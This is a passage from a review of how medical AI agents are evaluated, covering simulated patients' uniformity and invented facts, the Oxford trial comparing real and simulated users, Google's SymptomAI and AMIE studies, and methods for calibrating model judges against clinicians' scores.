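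Accuracy near 50% can mean that the conversations are alike or that the graders don't know what to look for. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the second possibility seriously. Its patients, played by GPT-4o, had already done well on the easier test, in which two experts considered 96.6% of the turns accurate and appropriate and found invented or false information in only 2.8%.

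Fifty psychology students read 20 short dialogues, half of them simulated. Half of the students got a hint that computers tend to write more formally, avoid "um" and "ah", repeat fewer words and sometimes give longer answers.

| | No hint | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Human dialogues identified correctly | 77.8% | 84.6% |
| Simulated dialogues identified correctly | 32.2% | 51.7% |
| Overall accuracy | 55.0% | 68.3% |

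Without the hint, the students reached the same 55% as the graders in the Verily study, mostly by calling everything human. A few sentences of advice raised this to 68%, although the dialogues were no different, so the first group had missed detectable differences. Clinicians who talk to patients every day might notice more than students do, and a medical dialogue agent might respond to features of the text that no grader has thought about.

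Resident doctors played the human patients in this study, working from a case. Doctors probably describe symptoms in a more orderly way than the public does, so a model that resembles them could be less like a real patient than the students' scores suggest.

*Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these differences for ten models, using acted conversations from the same collection. The people playing patients used 12.9 words per turn. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, at 11.8 and 13.2, but several models used around 40, and the older Mixtral used 89.7. All ten models used a more varied vocabulary than the people did and fewer interjections such as "um". No model was the most human-like on every measure, so a developer who picks a patient model for its reply length may get one with an unrealistic vocabulary.

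The models' replies also stayed closer in meaning to the question just asked. This probably matters more for testing an agent than the lack of filler words like "um". If the agent asks the woman with chest pain whether it hurts to swallow, she may start talking about her father. The agent then has to respond to her fear and return to the question, a skill that a simulated patient who always stays on topic doesn't test.

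### Whether a group of patients varies as people do

Graders who see one conversation at a time cannot notice that the simulated patients are all alike. *The Average Patient* looks for this problem in questionnaire answers. On one of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, respondents rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). The researchers compared simulated patients only with real respondents who had the same total score, so that differences between the groups would not simply reflect how severely ill they were.

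A small invented example shows why matching totals is not enough. Suppose three real and three simulated patients answer four such questions:

| Patient | Poor sleep | Low mood | Poor appetite | Poor concentration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Real B | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Real C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| **Real average** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **6** |
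| Simulated A | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Simulated B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Simulated C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **Simulated average** | **2** | **2** | **1** | **1** | **6** |

The averages match exactly for each symptom and for the total. Yet every real patient lacks two of the four symptoms, while every simulated patient has all four. An agent that assumed depressed people have every symptom would be right about all the simulated patients but wrong about half of the real patients' answers.

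At PHQ-9 totals from 15 to 24, real respondents answered "not at all" to 10–15% of the questions, while patients simulated by the 17 models did so for 0–4.5%. Two real people with the same total differed 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two simulated patients from the same model. A simple statistical classifier given only the nine answers distinguished simulated from real respondents with an area under the ROC curve of 0.68 to 0.86, although it could barely separate two samples of real people (0.56). Simulated patients can therefore be easy to recognise from their answers even when each transcript looks plausible on its own.

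The paper explains the lack of variety with an upper limit:

variety of answers ≤ information taken from the patient's description + randomness of the individual answers

All three quantities are measured in bits. If the description only names one of four levels of severity, it supplies at most 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions can identify one of four options. The rest of the variety has to come from chance, but the models tend to give the same answer each time. They seem to give the typical answer for the condition and severity, which produces the average patient of the title.

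Making the answers more random doesn't solve the problem, because real symptoms tend to occur together. Adding enough random noise to make the simulated answers as varied as real ones almost erased the pattern of which symptoms occurred together. Longer published character descriptions, larger models and more reasoning all helped somewhat, but none closed the gap. The most effective remedy was to give the model a real person's list of symptoms and have it supply only the wording. In interviews, this restored half to two thirds of the missing variation.

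These faults can lower an agent's score as well as raise it. The researchers had an agent interview simulated patients and rate their depression. Patients described only by severity seemed to have nearly every symptom, so the agent never had to recognise that one was absent. But the agent gave only about a quarter of them the severity named in their description, compared with about half of the patients based on real symptom profiles. This is probably partly because models exaggerate symptoms. Models instructed to be mildly depressed had a median total of 12 on the questionnaire, which counts as moderate. A developer who took the intended severity as the right answer would therefore count errors in the simulation as errors by the agent.

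People who pretend to be ill do not have the same problem, at least on a written questionnaire. In a separate study of post-traumatic symptoms, uninjured students answered a questionnaire as if they had been injured, after hearing that an injury would reduce their tuition fees. They answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same total scores. For models playing an injured student, the ratio was at most 0.37. This is encouraging for tests that use patient actors, although the students were not trained actors and did not have to keep up the pretence in conversation.

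*PSI-Bench* compares how simulated and human patients' conversations about depression develop, using seven models in each of two published systems for simulating patients. Throughout the first 16 turns, more than 40% of the human patients' messages repeated the problem with little reflection. The simulated patients began to move on from the problem around the third turn, and by the fourth their mood was improving quickly. They also wrote longer messages and differed less from one another. The choice of simulation system could matter more than the choice of model, and some small models came closer to the human conversations than larger ones did.

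Simulated patients who recover this quickly can inflate a counselling agent's scores. The model playing the counsellor could have caused some of the speed, but the findings held when the researchers used a different model. Twenty mental health professionals compared pairs of simulated patients, and their preferences matched the benchmark's ranking (kappa = 0.82). But the human conversations came from paid online volunteers and actors, because privacy rules make clinical recordings hard to obtain. The benchmark therefore shows that the models differ from people talking about depression, but not exactly how much they differ from patients in treatment.

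### Building in vagueness, forgetting and confusion

For several years, researchers have been trying to make simulated patients more difficult. In *LLM-empowered Chatbots for Psychiatrist and Patient Simulation* (2023), psychiatrists complained that a simulated patient was too calm and polite, and never played down its symptoms or refused to talk. After the researchers added instructions about emotion and resistance, the patient's language became more natural, and it sometimes expressed reluctance to seek help.

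Instructions like these can make a model invent facts. For example, a model playing a confused patient may add a symptom to sound more convincing. *VeriSim*, the system by Mansouri and colleagues, is designed to make the wording messy without changing the facts. It can vary a patient's memory, health literacy, emotional state, style of talking, willingness to disclose stigmatised habits and tendency to self-diagnose. The patient model drafts a reply with the chosen difficulties. A checker then splits the draft into separate medical claims and looks up each one in an index of medical terms linked to the patient's record. If a claim has no basis there, the patient model writes a new draft.

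For example, a patient whose record includes high blood pressure but not diabetes can say "I take my blood pressure pill" but not "I take my diabetes pill". The checker also rejects an omission unless it fits the patient's assigned difficulties, so a patient can forget when the pain began only if they were assigned a poor memory.

Changing a simulated patient's wording leaves most of the facts intact, but not all. When the researchers raised two difficulties from none to level 3 out of 4, a measure of how far the wording departed from the record rose from 0.12 to 0.63, and the share of facts that stayed true fell from 99.6% to 93.3%. The problem was larger in Shawon and colleagues' study, where 10.0% of the facts that distracted patients mentioned departed from their profiles, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients. Most of these inventions were minor, such as a headache or an over-the-counter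 painkiller. But if the woman with chest pain invented a course of ibuprofen, the agent would have a second plausible cause to consider, since ibuprofen can also irritate the gullet.

Difficult patients change agents' results considerably. In VeriSim, diagnostic accuracy fell by 15 to 25 percentage points and conversations became 34% to 55% longer. The antidepressant chatbot in Shawon and colleagues' study had to match what patients said to standard medical terms. It chose the right term for 81.9% of the facts when patients said things like "I'm on fluoxetine, 20 milligrams daily", but for 47.6% when they spoke of a morning pill for their nerves. Its recommendations also got worse. Matos and colleagues found that communication style could significantly change how urgent four models rated a patient's need for care.

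In *MedRoundsQA*, changing the model that played the patient made little difference to diagnostic accuracy. With GPT-4o as the doctor, diagnoses were right in 31% of 100 cases when GPT-4o also played the patient, 30% when DeepSeek-Chat did and 29% when Claude did. But all three patient models followed identical instructions, so the comparison could not reveal faults they shared. Together with the earlier results, this suggests that how a simulated patient behaves matters much more than which model plays it.

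It is less clear that the added difficulties make a group of simulated patients resemble real ones. Mansouri and colleagues gave every simulated patient two difficulties and chose how severe to make them. Their accuracy figures therefore measure how well agents perform under these difficult conditions, not in an ordinary clinic. If 30% of a clinic's patients communicated this badly and accuracy for them fell by 20 points, the clinic's overall accuracy would fall by only 6 points. Estimating the real effect requires knowing how common each difficulty is among the people who will use the agent.

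VeriSim treats its six difficulties as independent, but Shawon and colleagues note that limited health literacy is more common among older people and those with severe depression. Treating the difficulties as independent could therefore produce plenty of variety but in the wrong combinations, as random noise does on a questionnaire.

*Think Like a Doctor* (Won, Kook and Jo, 2026) made simulated patients vaguer. It built on PatientSim, which already varied patients' personality, language, memory and confusion, but whose patients still described their symptoms too precisely. In the new version, patients say something like "my belly feels weird" and leave out where the pain is, what it feels like, when it began, how long it lasts and what changes it. After interviewing physicians, the researchers also had fluent patients offer their own diagnosis and talkative ones make irrelevant remarks that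 obscure what they have left out.

Physicians who compared the two versions found the vaguer patients more realistic. The vagueness led to few false statements. Three annotators checked 265 of the patients' turns and found that only two (0.75%) contradicted the profile. This is an improvement, but mainly on the easiest test, which is whether a single patient is believable. Physicians can judge that without knowing whether simulated patients as a group are vague in as many different ways as real people.

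### Students with a human and an AI patient

A clinic most needs to know whether an agent would score the same with simulated patients as with people. In Bean and colleagues' Oxford trial, simulated users did not predict how the public fared. A Japanese trial made a similar comparison with medical students in place of agents (Yanagita, 2026). At Chiba University Hospital, 48 fifth-year students each interviewed both a physician playing a patient and GPT-4o playing one. Each student did the same two cases, depression and appendicitis, with both. The trial randomised the order and left at least three days between the physician and GPT-4o interviews.

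Two specialists scored the interviews on items from a standard clinical assessment. The students averaged 23.9 points with the human patient and 22.7 with the AI patient, a statistically significant difference. They did better with the human on history-taking and overall competence. The test statistic implies that the difference between each student's two scores had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, so perhaps three students in ten scored higher with the AI patient. A school might well rank its students differently depending on which kind of patient it used.

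The students spoke to the human face to face but typed to the AI, so the trial cannot show that the AI itself was a worse patient. Typing removed visual cues such as winces and nods, and may also have led the students to ask fewer questions. The specialists almost certainly knew which interviews were typed, which could have influenced their scores. The students reported no significant difference in rapport or satisfaction, and felt slightly more engaged when taking the history from the AI.

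Google's AMIE studies suggest that the medium matters, since doctors did better on rapport relative to the AI when they could talk by video. The result may also have little bearing on text-based agents, which communicate by typing whether a person or a model plays the patient. A fairer comparison would have the human patient type too, so that only the source of the replies differed.

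## What happens when people use the agents

To test whether simulation predicts how well an agent will work for the public, researchers need to run the same agent on the same cases with both real and simulated users. Bean and colleagues did this in their Oxford trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026.

### The Oxford trial

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about problems that can start at home, such as gallstones, a cold or a sudden, severe headache caused by bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed on the right level of care: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an emergency department or an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions they would consider, and the researchers combined these lists into an answer key.

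Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults read the scenarios and imagined that the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group. People in the control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Most participants did two scenarios, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The list of conditions counted as correct if at least one matched the answer key.

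The researchers also gave the models the full scenarios and asked them the same questions directly:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| A relevant condition came up in the chat with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%.

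The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a model, which implies that a little under half of the control group named one. The control group did not differ significantly from the others in choosing the right level of care. Across all four groups, 43.0% of these choices were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and people tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

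### Where the information went missing

A relevant condition came up in about 69% of the chats on average. So roughly 26 percentage points of the drop came before the model made a useful suggestion, and at least another 34 came afterwards, when people wrote down their answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, to see what went wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these users mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but the other nine never did. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to the diagnosis.

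The models also misinterpreted what users told them. In two chats, the model focused on a single term that was not central to the case ("pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other). In two more, the model first gave a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones when the user supplied more details. In another example, a model told a user to call a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same chat.

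In the most worrying example, two people described the headache scenario to GPT-4o in similar words, and it told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second person said the headache had come on suddenly, which is an important warning sign of bleeding, though Bean and colleagues present the difference in advice as inconsistency. A doctor would have asked the first person how the headache started. GPT-4o's failure is therefore much like the one in the chest-pain case, where the agent never asks about new medicines.

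The larger loss came after the models made their suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per chat, and 34.0% of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of these were correct. Picking from the models' suggestions at random would have given about 34%, so people were barely better than chance at telling the good suggestions from the bad. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI "seemed pretty confident".

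A rater who scores only what the agent says cannot see this loss. Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition in the largest share of chats, so a model judge checking transcripts for a correct suggestion would have ranked it first, but its users named the fewest relevant conditions on average. The differences between the models are small enough to be due to chance.

### Simulated users in the same scenarios

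Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, using instructions adapted from CRAFT-MD, the earlier test of models' questioning. The simulated user had to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the scenario in simple language, keep its messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. It talked to one of the three models until it had answered the same two questions as the human participants. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with each model, for a total of 300 conversations.

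| | Model alone | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Below 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Below 44.2% |

Simulating users removed a little over half of the overestimate that came from asking the models directly to name conditions. It removed none of the overestimate for level of care, where the simulated users did about as well as the models alone.

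The simulated users also varied much less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one, so running a scenario ten times gave little more information than running it once. *The Average Patient* found the same lack of variety in questionnaire answers.

The researchers also tested whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated users were hard for people. They used a regression coefficient, which measures how many points people's accuracy rises, on average, when the simulated users' accuracy rises by one point. It would be 1 if the two rose together point for point, and 0 if they were unrelated. These are the coefficients with their 95% confidence intervals:

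| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant condition | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

On level of care, when simulated users of GPT-4o scored 30 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 10 points higher. The simulated users' scores for naming conditions did not predict which scenarios people would find hard.

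The first row, unlike the second, makes the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. Simulated users nearly always scored 0% or 100% on a scenario, while people's scores were less extreme, and this lowers the coefficient even if both groups struggle with the same scenarios. With ten scenarios per model, the intervals imply correlations of roughly 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. A developer could therefore have used the simulation to get a rough idea of which scenarios would lead people to the wrong level of care, but not how often.

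The results don't show whether simulated users can pick the best agent, because people did about equally badly with all three models.

The simulated users probably did too well for two reasons. They had the scenario in front of them and no reason to leave things out, and GPT-4o can still recognise a good suggestion when told to have no medical knowledge. Simulators that add vagueness or forgetfulness might better reproduce how real users leave out details. They would not reproduce users' failure to recognise a good suggestion unless the simulated patient also had to decide what to do, but most simulated consultations end with the agent's diagnosis.

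Testing with members of the public can also be cheaper than one might expect. Paying the 1,298 participants £2.25 each cost about £2,900, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time, and data collection took less than eight weeks. Having one clinician rate 3,000 answers in the Rwandan study would cost several times as much.

### Healthy volunteers and replaced models

The participants were not ill, which limits what the trial can show about patients. Someone with real chest pain has more reason to read the agent's reply carefully than someone paid £2.25 to take part. A real patient can also answer questions the scenario doesn't cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down. But the participants had an accurate written description of their symptoms, which no patient has, and they weren't frightened. It is hard to say which effects are larger.

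This objection is weaker against the comparisons within the trial, because the control group was also healthy, and both the control group and the simulated users had the same scenarios. Acting from a script may explain why people did badly, but it doesn't by itself explain why those without a model named more relevant conditions.

A more serious objection is that developers have since replaced all three models. Bean and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on performance, but they doubt that better benchmark scores will necessarily help real users. More medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, since the models already got 94.9% right when given the whole scenario. To do better, a newer model would have to ask better questions or explain its suggestions more clearly.

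The models alone, however, chose the wrong level of care nearly half the time. Newer products may still have this problem. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of advice on when to seek care, cites a study in which ChatGPT Health recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases suitable for home care. That study used written cases without users, so it doesn't show what people would have done with the advice.

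### Agents that interview the user

Later research has focused on getting the agent to ask more questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a case that someone has already organized and what a patient first types.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking more questions helps with people who have symptoms of their own. The researchers, all at Google, offered an experimental agent through the Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomised 13,917 users to one of five versions. The basic version, Gemini 2.0 Flash with little extra instruction, let the user lead the conversation. The other four drew out more information, two with standard history-taking questions and two with questions the model chose.

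Each version listed possible diagnoses, and the list counted as accurate if its top five included a diagnosis the user had received from a healthcare provider. The two versions with standard questions were accurate in 77.5% of cases and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. All four were significantly more accurate than the basic version, by about 28% on average.

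This is good evidence that an agent can recover some of what users leave out, and it partly answers the objection about healthy volunteers. But the diagnoses were self-reported, and only 1,228 of the 13,917 users gave one. Clinicians reviewed the results for 517 of them. Some users already had their diagnosis when they started the chat, so they may have known which symptoms to mention.

Breda and colleagues found that the agent's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same transcripts (odds ratio 2.56). The clinicians could not ask their own questions, so the study compared only diagnosis, not whole consultations.

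The study does not address the larger loss in the Oxford trial. Breda and colleagues scored the agent's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what people concluded after reading the agent's suggestions. Even when a list of five contains the right answer, its reader could still choose among the five almost at random. None of these later studies repeated the Oxford design with a current model, so it is unknown whether people now choose better.

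### AMIE with clinic patients

Brodeur and colleagues studied patients with a doctor's appointment already booked, so nobody had to act on AMIE's advice alone. Of 114 people who started, 100 finished the chat, and the analysis covers the 98 who then saw their doctor. Schaekermann (2026) announced the peer-reviewed version in October, in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*.

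Seven internal medicine physicians took turns supervising by video call, watching the patient's shared screen with their own cameras off. They were to stop a chat if someone was at immediate risk of harm, if the AI seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked. After each chat, the supervisor talked to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

The supervisors did not stop any of the chats. According to the preprint, they made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and a third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. But Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats.

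None of the 100 chats was stopped, which is encouraging, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, so the study could not test whether AMIE sends people to hospital when it should. The patients knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them more careful about what they typed.

Clinicians rated the conversations favourably on every criterion in most cases. They gave unfavourable ratings only for incomplete histories: family history in four cases, past illnesses in two and medicines in one. AMIE's list of up to seven diagnoses included the final one in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and its top diagnosis was correct in 55 (56%).

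The accuracy figure may be slightly too high. Three internists who had not seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from each patient's records eight weeks later. But in 52 cases, the records contained a doctor's judgement but no confirming test, and many of the doctors had read AMIE's suggested diagnoses before the visit. If those suggestions influenced them, the researchers were scoring AMIE partly against its own output. AMIE did tend to be more accurate in these cases, although this could also be because the illnesses were easier to diagnose.

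Raters found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in the quality of their diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of their treatment plans. The doctors' plans were significantly more practical and cost-effective. As with model judges, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two are equivalent. The doctors also had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, read the medical records and, in many cases, consult AMIE's summary.

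The blinding was only partly successful. In 84% of cases, raters guessed whether AMIE or a doctor had written the plan or diagnosis, and about 70% of those guesses were right (59% of all cases). The eight raters' initials match those of listed authors. Some raters had also supervised chats, but none rated a chat they had supervised. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs many of its authors. The researchers registered the study in advance, which limits their freedom to choose favourable outcomes afterwards.

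### What patient actors could not show

The patients trusted AMIE less than patient actors had in Google's earlier simulated study. Fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or seemed honest and trustworthy. Actors have no private information at stake, so their trust ratings are a poor guide to patients'. Having a supervisor on the video call may have made the patients more wary, but they would also have had reason to worry about how a company handles their medical details.

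Patients also gave lower ratings than clinicians on all four qualities that both groups scored, including empathy and how well AMIE understood their concerns. So if a model judge agrees with clinicians on empathy, that is limited evidence about what patients experience.

Two patients had to leave the study because their real concerns, a pregnancy and a mental health problem, were not the ones listed on their bookings. A patient actor follows a script and would not have raised a different concern unless the researchers had planned it.

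The researchers could also observe what happened after the chat. Doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 of them they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary, which a simulated consultation could not have revealed. In 33 of the other 44, they found this material helpful for preparing, and in 25 they thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

But without a comparison group, we can't tell whether AMIE improved the visits. A trial of another agent, PreA, at two centres in China included a comparison group. The review article *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes its results for 2,069 patients. Specialists spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own and 4.41 minutes with those who had not. PreA's users also found it easier to communicate with the specialist (3.99 on a five-point scale, compared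 with 3.44).

The specialists found PreA's reports more helpful than the control group's, but the control reports contained only age and sex, so they were easy to improve on. Patients spent about three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so it saved time for doctors but not for patients.

### Patients' health afterwards

None of these studies compared the health of patients who used an agent with that of similar patients who did not. Nobody in the Oxford trial had the illness in question. Brodeur and colleagues reviewed eight weeks of medical records to establish the diagnosis, not to find out whether AMIE had helped patients recover. Shorter visits and easier communication are useful, but patients can have both and still receive the wrong treatment.

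In the chest-pain case too, the consultation that clinicians rate higher may not be the one that leads to better health. The agent might ask about new medicines, correctly suspect the doxycycline and explain kindly how to take it. Clinicians would rate this highly, but if the woman forgets the advice and keeps swallowing her capsules in bed, her gullet will go on hurting. Another agent might give her a clumsy consultation that worries her enough to see a doctor, who solves the problem the next day.

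Evidence on health outcomes is also scarce for simpler tools. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included four studies, all of rule-based systems without machine learning. Three compared the tool's advice with a nurse's or doctor's assessment, and the fourth looked at what care patients used in the next 48 hours.

In the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, compares testing AI systems with real users to clinical trials of new medicines. A trial that measured patients' health, as drug trials do, would need to be large because serious harm is rare. Suppose 2% of patients come to harm from a late diagnosis and an agent halves this to 1%. Researchers would need about 2,300 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.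 SymptomAI had more than enough participants for this, but all of them talked to an agent, so it had no comparison group without one.

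## Correcting model judges with a sample of clinicians' scores

A clinic can't run a trial with patients every time its agent changes, so it will probably use a model judge for routine tests. The judge is likely to be biased, but clinicians' scores for a few dozen or a few hundred outputs can help reduce the bias. Researchers can use those scores to retrain the judge, to convert its scores to the clinicians' scale, or to correct its average score without changing the judge.

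### Retraining a judge on a few cases

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) further trained (fine-tuned) an open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores to produce PrecepTron. Each training example consisted of a rubric, a written answer and the physicians' score for that answer. The researchers kept the model's original weights fixed and trained a much smaller set of added weights, which limits how far a few examples can distort the model.

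The examples came from GRAND-ROUNDS, a dataset the same team assembled, mostly from seven published studies. It contains 9,217 scores that 11 physicians gave to answers by 160 clinicians and nine AI models. The answers are written diagnoses, treatment decisions and consultation notes, so neither the dataset nor PrecepTron covers conversations with patients.

Before any retraining, the researchers gave the published rubrics to three leading commercial models, whose scores differed from the physicians' and from one another's. The hardest rubric awards up to 19 points for diagnostic reasoning. For the same answers on that rubric, physicians and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gave an average of 74% of the marks, GPT-5 gave 59% and Claude Opus 4.6 gave 57%. But on emergency department cases, Claude gave higher scores than physicians did, at 82% compared with 78%. A clinic that measures a judge's bias on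 one task therefore can't assume it will be the same on the next.

PrecepTron trained on 2 to 46 cases per task. The table shows how often each judge agreed with physicians on other cases. A judge's score counted as agreement if it differed from the physicians' score by no more than one point on the 0-to-5 scale used for the hospital and emergency cases, or by no more than 10% of the maximum score on the other rubrics.

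| Task | Qwen3-32B before training | PrecepTron | Best commercial judge | Two physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of published hospital cases | 82% | 92% | 87% | 92% |
| Diagnostic reasoning (19-point rubric) | 46% | 61% | 68% | 67% |
| Treatment decisions | 72% | 80% | 84% | 95% |
| Consultation notes | 76% | 81% | 82% | 77% |
| Emergency department cases | 87% | 91% | 91% | 88% |

The largest gain, from 46% to 61%, took only 93 scored answers to two cases. The 185 answers in the test came from four other cases, so the result could differ on new cases. The percentages also understate how far PrecepTron was behind physicians. Its weighted kappa on this rubric was 0.80, compared with 0.92 between physicians.

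Gemini did slightly better on the same rubric without any training, so a hospital that could use Gemini would have had little reason to train its own judge for this task. It would still have needed physicians' scores to find that out, since GPT-5 and Claude agreed with physicians only 30% and 28% of the time. PrecepTron's advantage is that it can run on a single large graphics processor inside the hospital, so patients' records never have to leave the building.

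Physicians gave most of the answers high scores, so a model judge can look accurate by giving nearly everything a high score. Buckley and colleagues therefore used balanced resampling. They sorted the training answers into low, middle and high scores, then repeated answers from the smaller groups until all three were the same size or a group had grown fivefold.

On consultation notes, leaving out balancing barely changed the percentage agreement (77% instead of 79%), but weighted kappa fell from 0.72 to 0.51. On the other four tasks it made little difference, and three of them had slightly higher agreement without it. Balancing seems to be more an easy precaution than the main reason the training worked.

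Putting the scored examples in the judge's prompt was less reliable than training on them. With five examples, Qwen3-32B's agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. A program that searched for a better prompt lowered agreement on treatment decisions from 72% to 63%. The balance of the examples can matter in prompts too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a study outside medicine, found that a judge became far too lenient when most of its examples were acceptable answers, and this inflated one benchmark score by 26.8 percentage points. The judge did not become too strict when most were unacceptable.

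### Copying a panel's leniency

PrecepTron then rescored the answers from five published studies, excluding the cases it had trained on, and reproduced their main findings without new physician ratings. Two of the studies had found that GPT-4 did at least as well as doctors using conventional resources, one in diagnosis and the other in treatment decisions. Another had found that diagnoses in a Boston emergency department became more accurate between triage and admission.

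This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because PrecepTron learned from the scores of the same physicians whose conclusions it reproduced. Four of the five studies also have a first author who co-wrote the PrecepTron paper. If those physicians scored too generously, PrecepTron will too. Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that the method reproduces a study's standard without checking whether that standard was right.

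GPT-5 saw only the beginning of one case, about a 70-year-old woman with a racing heart and fatigue. It suggested an overactive thyroid and two heart rhythm disorders. She actually had an abnormal channel between her gullet and the sac around her heart, caused by an earlier procedure to treat one of those disorders. PrecepTron gave GPT-5's list full marks, although the rubric allows them only when the list includes the correct diagnosis. The researchers call this a borderline judgement that may reflect the leniency of the physician who supplied the training scores.

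Copying a panel is still useful because a developer can compare a new model with results from several years ago on the same scale, even if the original physicians are no longer available. Buckley and colleagues also suggest training a judge on local physicians' scores to adapt a national test to one region. Nobody has shown that this would help a judge detect the demographic bias that Rwandan clinicians saw and five model judges did not, but checking this would be a good test of the method.

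A cheap judge also makes larger experiments possible. The researchers gave GPT-5 gradually longer openings of 50 published cases and used PrecepTron to score thousands of answers. When GPT-5 saw about 40 words or fewer, its ten suggested diagnoses included the right one in 42% of cases, but it ranked that diagnosis first in only 12%. The researchers suspect that the rubrics reward good guesses. If so, a judge trained to apply them exactly as physicians do will reward the same guesses.

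### Converting a jury's scores to the clinicians' scale

If a judge ranks answers in roughly the right order but scores them too harshly, researchers can convert its scores without changing the model. Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) did this in South Africa in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, a study funded by the Gates Foundation.

Panels of two specialists first diagnosed 300 hospital cases themselves. They then compared their diagnoses with 330 from AI models and ward doctors, and scored each of the 330 from 1 to 5 on the main diagnosis, the list of alternatives, the reasoning and the patient's safety. A jury of Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored the same 330 diagnoses. Like the judge of answers to surgical patients at the Mayo Clinic, the jury was given a reference, which here was the panels' diagnoses and reasoning.

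The jury's average scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the panels', depending on the criterion. Its ordering agreed better with theirs, with Spearman correlations from 0.52 for safety to 0.68 for the main diagnosis.

To correct the level, the researchers used isotonic regression. For each score from a judge, this method finds the clinicians' average score for the same answers, with the rule that a higher score from the judge can never convert to a lower one from the clinicians. If two neighbouring averages break the rule, the method merges them. Here is an invented example with the same number of answers at each level:

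| Judge's score | Clinicians' average | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The averages for scores of 2 and 3 are in the wrong order, so both scores become 3.1. Linear interpolation corrects scores between whole numbers, so a 3.5 becomes 3.75. The correction can vary with the score, which is useful if the judge scores mediocre answers too low but excellent ones accurately.

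Rouillard and colleagues fitted the conversion on four fifths of the diagnoses and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested it on every diagnosis. The average difference between the jury and the panels disappeared. The typical error fell from 1.4–1.7 points to 1.0–1.3. Weighted kappa rose from 0.44 to 0.54 for the main diagnosis, but only from 0.33 to 0.36 for safety.

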